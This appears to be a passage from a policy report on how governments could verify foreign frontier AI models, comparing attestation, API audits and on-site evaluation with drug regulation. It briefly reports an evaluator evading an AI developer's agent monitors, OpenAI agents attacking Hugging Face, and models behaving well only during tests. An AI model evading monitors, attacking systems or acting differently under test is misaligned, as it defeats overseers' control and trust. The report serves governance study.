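If a developer will not attest its public servers, an evaluator can look for statistical differences between their answers and those of a genuine copy of the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that sends each question to the API only once but needs many answers to each question from the genuine copy.

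For each question, a tester can collect 99 answers from a genuine copy of the model and one from the API, then score all 100 by the same rule and rank them. If the API serves the same model, its answer is equally likely to take any rank. Over 200 questions, about 20 of the API's answers should fall in the bottom tenth. If 60 do, the API is almost certainly serving something different. Experiments with this method covered models that had been compressed, trained further or replaced entirely, and included three major public APIs. The questions can look like ordinary traffic, so a provider would have trouble giving them special treatment.

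A determined provider still has ways to avoid detection. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that substitute another model for only some requests, or that recognise benchmark questions and send them to the real model. If a provider substituted another model in 5 per cent of requests, about ten of the 200 questions would go to the substitute, which is probably too few to notice.

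An evaluator of a closed foreign model usually has no genuine copy to compare with the public service. It might be able to collect reference answers while it has access to the model on a protected machine, and later compare them with the public service's answers. Different answers would not prove that the developer had changed the weights, because new instructions or filters can also change the answers.

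### Verifying how a developer trained a model

Protected hardware can also sign statements about training. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the machine hashes the training data and the starting model, trains the model, hashes the finished model, and signs all the hashes together. An outsider can then confirm that the finished model came from that data through that process, without seeing the data or the weights.

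Training data is often too large for protected memory, and the software usually reads it from disk in random order. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore use a hash that the machine updates as it reads each item, and the final hash is the same whatever the order. If someone alters an item on the disk before the machine reads it, the final hash changes. On a prototype with an H100 chip, the system made common operations less than 11 per cent slower.

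This works only if the developer trains in protected hardware from the start, so it cannot verify claims about models that already exist. Asad and Grunseid's training experiments used eight chips, with models of about 40 billion weights, whereas frontier training runs use thousands. The protection slowed training by 10 to 13 per cent, which would add more than $10 million to the cost of a $100 million training run.

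A hash of the data also does not reveal what the data contains. The evaluator would need the developer's agreement to run a program inside the protected machine that searches the data for test questions or answers copied from a rival's model. Such a search could help settle disputes over whether Chinese developers copied American models, but a developer that had copied one would be unlikely to agree to it.

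Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to trust a chip maker. They show mathematically that a computer performed a calculation correctly, without revealing the inputs. Chantasantitam and colleagues judge that existing zero-knowledge proofs do not meet their requirements, which include efficiency and handling many kinds of claim.

| Method | What researchers have shown | What remains untested |
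|---|---|---|
| Running a model in protected hardware | Models of 397 billion weights on eight chips | Models spread over several machines |
| Double-blind testing with real secrets | One light commercial model on one chip | Frontier-size models and agents with tools |
| Statistical checks on APIs | Trials on three major public APIs | Reliable detection when a provider actively evades |
| Signed claims about training | A prototype with an H100 chip | A frontier training run |
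| All six steps together | Nothing yet | The whole arrangement |

### Retained samples, batch certificates and chain of custody

Drug regulators use older methods to connect the product they tested with the product on sale. Manufacturers keep samples of each batch, usually until a year after its expiry date, so that a laboratory can test them again if something goes wrong. In the 1980s some American generic drug makers submitted brand-name products for testing in place of their own, as Ranbaxy's scientists later described doing. The FDA then required laboratories that run bioequivalence studies to keep samples of what they tested, so that the manufacturer could not swap them afterwards.

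Like the seal on a sample bottle, a published hash shows whether anyone has changed the weights, but an evaluator has nothing to test if the developer has deleted them. METR had a similar problem after the Hugging Face break-in, when it could not query the research model that OpenAI had deactivated. An evaluator therefore needs the developer to promise to keep each tested version for several years. The developer could also deposit an encrypted copy with a third party and divide the key so that nobody could decrypt the copy alone. Unlike tablets, stored weights do not decay, and an evaluator can test them any number of times.

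A batch certificate gives the test results for one batch of a drug, and in the EU a named expert must certify each batch before it goes on sale. An attestation is harder to falsify than a person's signature, but it covers only what the machine ran, while the expert is responsible for whether the whole batch meets the rules.

Chain of custody is a record of everyone who handled a sample between the factory and the laboratory. It matters less for weights, because a file with the right hash is unchanged, whoever handled it. The developer will still want the record, because anyone who handled the file could have kept a copy.

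A hash comparison is also cruder than a laboratory test, which can show that a 100-milligram tablet is nearly right because it contains 98 milligrams of the drug. Changing one weight in a trillion gives a completely different hash, so a mismatch doesn't show how much a model has changed. If a developer serves customers a compressed copy, as Z.ai seemed to do with GLM-5.2, its hash will not match the original's, even if the two give almost the same answers. The developer would have to publish a hash for each copy, and the evaluator would have to check that the copies behave alike.

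### What a matching hash leaves open

Two services can use identical weights and behave differently. The developer may give the model new standing instructions, connect it to more powerful tools or change the filters around it. AISI, for example, tests some models with the filters against hacking turned off.

The check can also miss further training. A developer can train a small add-on, called an adapter, and load it alongside the original file. The adapter changes the model's behaviour, but the original file's hash stays the same.

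The developer could include the adapters, instructions, tools and filters in the signed report, but it may change some of these every week. Evaluators could borrow a rule from drug manufacturing, where companies need approval for major changes but only have to report minor ones. The evaluators would first have to agree on which changes to a model are minor, and a one-line instruction can sometimes matter more than a month of training.

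Hashes cannot show that a developer has declared all its models. An evaluator could match every hash a developer publishes and still not know about a stronger model on the developer's private servers. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). An evaluator without that cooperation would need other evidence, such as records of how the developer used its computing power.

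### Simpler arrangements

An evaluator can avoid most of this technology by visiting the developer. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for serious misbehaviour. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the researcher disabled or evaded the monitors with modest effort. An evaluator on site can also learn things about the company's conduct that a hash cannot show. But such a visit takes weeks of a specialist's time, and any test questions still pass through the developer's machines. A foreign evaluator may also be refused a visa, or be subject to an order like the American one of June 2026.

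Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary that sees both sides' secrets and tells each only what it needs to know. This could be an institute in a third country, such as Singapore. This arrangement would need no new technology, but both sides would have to trust the intermediary, and holding both sets of secrets would make it an attractive target for spies. The developer's government would also have to let the weights leave the country. If the third country instead hosted a protected machine in a guarded data centre, its staff would not need to see either side's secrets, and neither side would have physical access to the hardware.

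Supervised API access is the easiest arrangement to set up. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes daily contact with the two institutes during critical phases of their testing. Such contact takes staff time on both sides, and the developer can still see the questions. An evaluator can limit this exposure by running its most sensitive questions only on a protected machine and retiring the others after use. An institute with 500 questions that uses 100 in each test would need to write new ones after five tests.

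## Three kinds of foreign developer, and where the comparison with drugs fails

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research led to today's AI models, wants governments to approve AI systems much as the FDA approves drugs (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Harvard researchers Carpenter and Ezell doubted that frontier AI met the conditions that make drug approval possible. Their doubts apply with more force when the evaluator has no legal power over the developer.

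Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go further, for instance by selling it. The company tests more thoroughly than it otherwise would because its sales depend on the results and it will need the same regulator's approval for its next product. For this to work, the regulator must know what the product is, which companies make it and what harm to look for. It must also be able to detect tests or product development done without permission.

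### The objections, tested on current models

A drug is a molecule with a fixed structure, so researchers can pool results from thousands of patients who took it. An AI model is harder to define as a product because further training and the software around it can both change its risks. Carpenter and Ezell doubted that a regulator could say when a changed model counts as a new one. That question still arises with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Aerdts (2026), the Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, told parliament in August that a model's abilities come largely from its "harness", the technical infrastructure around it. That probably overstates the harness's role, but an evaluator who tested only the weights would miss whatever the harness adds.

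One answer is to narrow each finding. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose that a finding should hold only for the version, tools, safeguards, users and purposes that the evaluator examined, and should not transfer automatically to another country or group of users. This defines the product clearly enough, but every important change calls for another review, and a government that relies on another country's report must check how far its own circumstances differ.

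Carpenter and Ezell's more fundamental objection concerns uncertainty. Drug reviewers know that many medicines strain the liver, and they have decades of statistics on how often and how badly. With AI, people may be able to list possible harms but not assign probabilities to them, and there may be harms nobody has imagined. Testers who attack a model to find its faults mostly try the attacks they have thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests of financial firms before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

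This objection has weakened for hacking, where testers can count how often a model breaks into a practice network and compare the results with real incidents. But they still have little to compare their results with for biological weapons or loss of control over a model. Models also still surprise their developers, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Carpenter and Ezell also worried that models might behave well only during tests, and researchers have since observed models doing this.

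Carpenter and Ezell's point that an AI model can do harm before it is sold looks stronger than it did in 2024. A drug that fails its trials usually stays on a shelf, where it endangers hardly anyone, but an unreleased AI model can be stolen or can do damage during testing, as OpenAI's research model did at Hugging Face. They ask whether a regulator would have to approve large training runs, or even the operation of big data centres, as well as sales.

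Harm can also reach people who never use the model. If the FDA keeps a bad tablet out of the United States, Americans are safe from it. If Belgium bans a dangerous model, a criminal in another country can still use it to attack a Belgian hospital. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think common rules across countries matter far more for AI than for medicine.

Some observers were unsure in 2024 whether a few large companies or many small ones would build the most capable models. So far the leading developers are few and easy to identify, which helps a regulator. But open-weight models have followed within months, so a dangerous ability does not stay with those few companies for long.

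### What approval could still offer

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval of AI. They point out that American drug regulation began with a 1906 law that only let the government inspect medicines already on sale and remove bad ones. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and in 1962 Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Over those decades, scientists developed the statistics and trial methods that regulators now use. Carpenter and Ezell think that lighter rules for AI, such as registering models and reporting incidents, could produce the knowledge that an approval system would need.

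Drug regulators' history is also encouraging about competition between countries. European regulators long asked for less evidence than the FDA did, but Europe moved towards the American standard rather than the United States lowering its own to match.

They think the two greatest obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing rigorous tests and the lack of established signs that a model could cause a catastrophe. They also concede that learning by experience is a poor plan if the worst harm comes early. Even drug regulators struggle with enforcement once they have given up their veto. Companies had promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, but five years later they had completed only 26.

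A group of experts convened by the AI Now Institute put more weight on information. In *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, they credit the FDA with making drug companies produce knowledge that nobody would otherwise have had. They think similar record-keeping rules for AI would be a large improvement even without an approval requirement. An outside evaluator could copy this part of the drug system most easily. But the same experts trace the FDA's power to its control over entry to the market, and a developer that doesn't need anyone's approval has less reason to keep good records for a foreign evaluator.

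### No customs post, no recall and no safe dose

Carpenter and Ezell say little about what happens when a dangerous product crosses a border. A shipment of tablets has to pass through a port or an airport, where the FDA can stop it. But a file of a trillion one-byte weights can be downloaded without going through customs, in a little over two hours on a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

No one can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. After a drug recall, pharmacies return their stock, and any tablets left in people's homes eventually expire. Downloaded weights keep working, and the model may become more dangerous as people write better software around it. If evaluators discover a hidden fault after publication, the developer can release a corrected version, but anyone who wants the fault can keep the old one. The most important evaluation of an open-weight model is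 therefore the one before publication.

Closed models can be withdrawn within hours, but they change quickly. Kalkar and colleagues put the average interval between a leading developer's releases at about two months. CAISI needed 22 days to test GLM-5.2. If the developer then had two weeks to respond to the findings, a report would cover the latest model for only about 24 days. An evaluator can keep up only by agreeing on access and methods in advance and repeating a short set of tests on each version.

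Drug regulators can also judge a drug's safety at a given dose. Toxicologists raise the dose until harm appears, and doctors prescribe well below that level. The closest equivalent for an AI model is the number of attempts made at a task or the computing power used on it, and an attacker can choose either freely.

AI evaluation has no agreed endpoint either. According to Carpenter and Ezell, regulators in some areas of medicine now approve most or all new drugs on surrogate endpoints, such as tumour growth, in place of outcomes patients care about, such as survival. Scientists can check a surrogate by following patients until they recover or die. A benchmark score is also a surrogate, but the catastrophe it stands in for has not happened, so nobody can check how well the score predicts it.

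Politicians and companies have begun to propose limits. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, calls for official hazard levels for AI within six months, like those for nuclear sites and dangerous germs. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic has suggested to Congress that the government act if an evaluation finds an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This defines a catastrophe clearly but does not specify which test result would show that one was likely.

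### A closed-model company that sells in the evaluator's market

Suppose a government combined the methods that have worked for drugs with newer technical ones. The developer would submit a file of precise statements, with a fingerprint of the tested model. Evaluators would visit the developer's offices to check the records behind the file, run secret tests on a protected machine, and share their findings with other governments. If the developer made a false statement, the government would disregard all the developer's evidence until an outside auditor had checked it. How much this could achieve depends mainly on what the developer sells and where.

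The arrangement works best for a company like Anthropic or OpenAI, which sells closed models in Europe. A European government can make sales or public contracts conditional on cooperation, and its threat to withhold them is more believable if the country can manage without the model. The Dutch government judged in August that losing any single AI model would do little direct harm to the country's competitiveness, because good alternatives remained. The country might therefore be able to bear a ban on one developer's model, but it could not bear a ban on all the American ones, since Aerdts also conceded that Europe has nothing comparable to Fable or Mythos.

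The evaluator could establish which model customers use if the company's public servers issued signed reports. Rerunning the tests would show whether the reported scores were roughly right. The evaluator would have to visit the company to learn whether it had left out bad runs, because that requires comparing the company's test logs with its records of computing time. A visit would also reveal a good deal about security and internal use, but only for the period the visitors examined.

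A dishonest company could give some customers a different version of the model, record failed tests as something else, or move sensitive work to a subsidiary outside the agreed scope. This is risky because suppliers, cloud companies and former employees hold records that may contradict the company's account. A company can also avoid the arrangement lawfully by keeping its newest model out of the market, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

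The American government would at least have to avoid interfering with the arrangement. According to Aerdts, it gave the Dutch cabinet no notice of the order that cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. A standing export licence that named the evaluators in advance would make such an interruption less likely. American states could help too. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028, and a foreign government could require developers to share the full report as a condition of sale.

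### An open-weight company that sells little there

A Chinese developer that publishes its weights and earns little in Europe can ignore a European request for a file or a visit. But the evaluator can download the model and measure its abilities without asking. Cloud providers that host the model and businesses that build products on it are also within the evaluator's legal reach, and it could require them to use only versions whose fingerprints match one it has tested. The developer would notice if it lost foreign customers as a result, and it may also want a good reputation abroad.

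Some private auditing proposals do not cover this kind of developer. Brundage and colleagues limit theirs to closed-weight models, so their assurance levels would not apply to open-weight models from DeepSeek or Moonshot.

The evaluator can verify the model's version with certainty on its own copy and on any host that provides signed reports, but not on the developer's own online service. It can test the model's abilities itself, so it has little need to trust the developer's results. It can learn very little about how the developer built the model. Once the weights are public, nobody needs to steal them, so how well the developer guards them hardly matters.

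Evasion here would mostly mean leaving things out. The developer could withhold details of its training data, build in behaviour that appears only under rare conditions, or publish a weaker model and keep a stronger one private. It could also publish a model before outsiders had time to test it.

More time before publication would therefore help more than any penalty afterwards. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends releasing open models in phases, according to their abilities and the risk of misuse. Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 came close to this, because the British and American institutes could report their first results before the weights were due. But if they had found something alarming, they could only have asked Moonshot to wait, while the Chinese government could have ordered it to. Beijing would also have to let Moonshot share training records, which China's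 data law may prevent.

### A company that keeps its strongest model to itself

The hardest case is a company that uses its best model only for its own work, such as research on the next one. No customer would lose anything if a foreign government banned that model, so the evaluator has leverage only through whatever else the company sells. European lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such a model. The evaluator may not know that the model exists, so instead of the usual question about versions, it has to ask whether the company has declared all its models.

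The best outside evidence is computing power. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes data centres regularly reporting to governments how much their chips are used. An auditor could also send random chips a puzzle, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 kinds of check that governments could use if they agreed to restrict AI research. It notes that researchers need computing power to test their ideas and that few people can do frontier research, so governments could monitor researchers as well as chips. But it also predicts that AI will automate much of the research, which would leave fewer people who could report a violation.

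These accounts would have to be very precise. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and cannot explain a tenth of their use over 60 days, or 14.4 million chip-hours. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a reasonable rate for an H100 chip, that is about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is Belfield's figure for the whole training of GPT-4. The company could hide a great deal of further training on an existing model in a gap of that size, though not the training of one of today's largest models.

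A company could evade such checks by calling a finished model an experiment, or by splitting the work across several data centres. Not disclosing the model may be enough, since a foreign evaluator cannot ask about a model it has never heard of.

For now, outsiders see these models only by invitation. Kalkar and colleagues report that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with privileges like those of employees, and that disputes have already begun over what the evaluators may publish. To learn more, a foreign government would need the home government to require companies to declare their strongest internal models, and to inspect them and pass on the findings.

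| | Closed model sold in the evaluator's market | Open-weight model with few sales there | Strongest model kept for internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | Sales, public contracts and fines | Local hosts and business users; reputation | The company's other products, if it sells any there |
| Is the tested model the one in use? | Yes, with signed reports from public servers | Yes for downloaded copies, but not for the developer's own service | Only if the company declares the model and admits evaluators |
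| Are the results true and complete? | Largely, after repeat tests and a check of logs on site | The evaluator can measure ability itself, but cannot check the developer's private tests | No, without an invitation |
| Was it built, guarded and used as described? | Partly, for the period of the visit | Almost nothing about how it was built | Partly, with long access on site |
| Likely evasion | Different versions for different customers, missing runs, work moved elsewhere | Undisclosed training, hidden behaviour, publication before anyone can test | Silence, misleading labels, work spread over several sites |
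| What the home government must do | Permit access and not interrupt it | Require a delay before publication and let training records leave the country | Require disclosure, inspect and share the findings |

### Public institutes and private verifiers

A public institute can keep its test questions secret and, if its government gives it the power, penalise a developer. But it needs staff it may not be able to hire, and when its officials work abroad they represent a foreign government. Private verifiers could do some of the work. Kalkar and colleagues describe independent verification organisations as licensed expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. These bodies would supply findings and governments would decide how to act on them, much as they do with inspection reports under the EU–US drug annex. In September California passed the first state law for licensing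 such bodies, but it does not require developers to use them.

A private verifier might also cross borders more easily than an official. Under the June order against foreign nationals, an American team working for a European regulator might have kept its access if Anthropic could have separated permitted users from the rest. The US government could still have restricted what the team sent to the regulator.

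The obvious weakness is that developers at present usually choose their outside evaluators and often pay them. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis, when a bank that did not get a top rating from one agency could go to another. Suppose a model has a serious fault and each verifier independently has an 80 per cent chance of finding it. A developer that hires one verifier gets a false pass a fifth of the time. A developer that can hire three and publish only the best report gets a false pass about half the time. Drug companies also chose and paid GVK Biosciences to test their products, and it took a French inspector to discover the misconduct of GVK's staff.

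Kalkar and colleagues propose that the law require developers to pay into a common fund, whose administrators would choose and pay the verifier. A verifier could not sell advice to the companies it examines, and its pay could not depend on the result. If a developer withheld evidence, the verifier could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, instead of giving a pass. A separate body would license the verifiers and review samples of their work.

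This would remove the developer's choice but not all of its influence. The AI Now Institute's experts warn that the FDA must regularly submit its budgets to the drug companies whose fees support it, which gives the industry leverage. The fund would need rules that keep developers out of discussions of its budget. A government also cannot collect fees from a developer that sells nothing in its jurisdiction, though it could charge the local companies that host an open-weight model.

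Verifiers may also share the developers' outlook without taking their money. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the few qualified people tend to know one another and to have similar ideas about which risks matter. Hiring specialists from medicine, banking or accident investigation would help, as would having a second team repeat some of the work.

The developer's home country may choose a regulator with closer ties to the industry. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) reported in July that AI companies and the administration could soon agree on a regulator modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body funded by American brokerage firms. Such a body might get good access, but foreign governments would have reason to ask who controlled its findings.

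Kalkar and colleagues want a neutral authority to make legally binding decisions in disputes over access. A foreign regulator cannot impose such an authority on a developer, but it could put an arbitration clause in a contract. Most countries, including the United States and China, have signed the 1958 New York Convention, under which their courts enforce foreign arbitration awards. An award for breach of a commercial access contract might therefore be easier to enforce in San Francisco or Beijing than a regulator's fine, though no contract would override an export ban.

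### An international agency

The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* sorts scholars' proposals for international AI bodies into seven models, from scientific panels to agencies that enforce restrictions. Two of the proposals would let outsiders check on foreign developers.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that would certify countries, as international bodies already do in some form for aviation and shipping. Each country's own regulator would deal with its developers, so foreign inspectors would not need to see the developers' secrets. Members would refuse imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. This would give customs officers a role again, because they can stop a car at the border but not a model. But an officer looking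 at a car cannot tell which model helped to design its brakes. The home country would also need a regulator strong enough for the country to be certified, and CAISI lacks the legal powers for that.

Belfield's proposed agency would go further and monitor companies and data centres directly, as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear sites. Belfield defends the nuclear comparison against critics who say that software is intangible by arguing that training a frontier model still takes enormous buildings full of scarce chips, which inspectors can find and count. Only countries that accepted the agency's checks could import the best chips. Belfield concedes the plan would be much less compelling if developers learned to train models with far less computing power or to spread the work over many places. The United States would also hold most of the leverage, because it controls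 exports of the leading chips, yet it would be the country most in need of inspection.

The agency was supposed to grow out of joint testing by national AI institutes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes their network as frayed since the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments. The United States still tested Kimi K3 with Britain in July, but two allies testing a rival's model is very different from either country letting foreigners inspect its own models.

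On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before release and asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards and verify compliance. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Most frontier developers are based in the United States and China.

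Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries could start and let others join later. The signatories could agree on one form of file, test open-weight models together before recommending them to hospitals and ministries, and charge developers a common fee for access to their combined markets. A body that began this way could learn a fair amount about the models its members buy, but almost nothing about a model that a company in California or Beijing kept to itself, unless that company's government chose to help.
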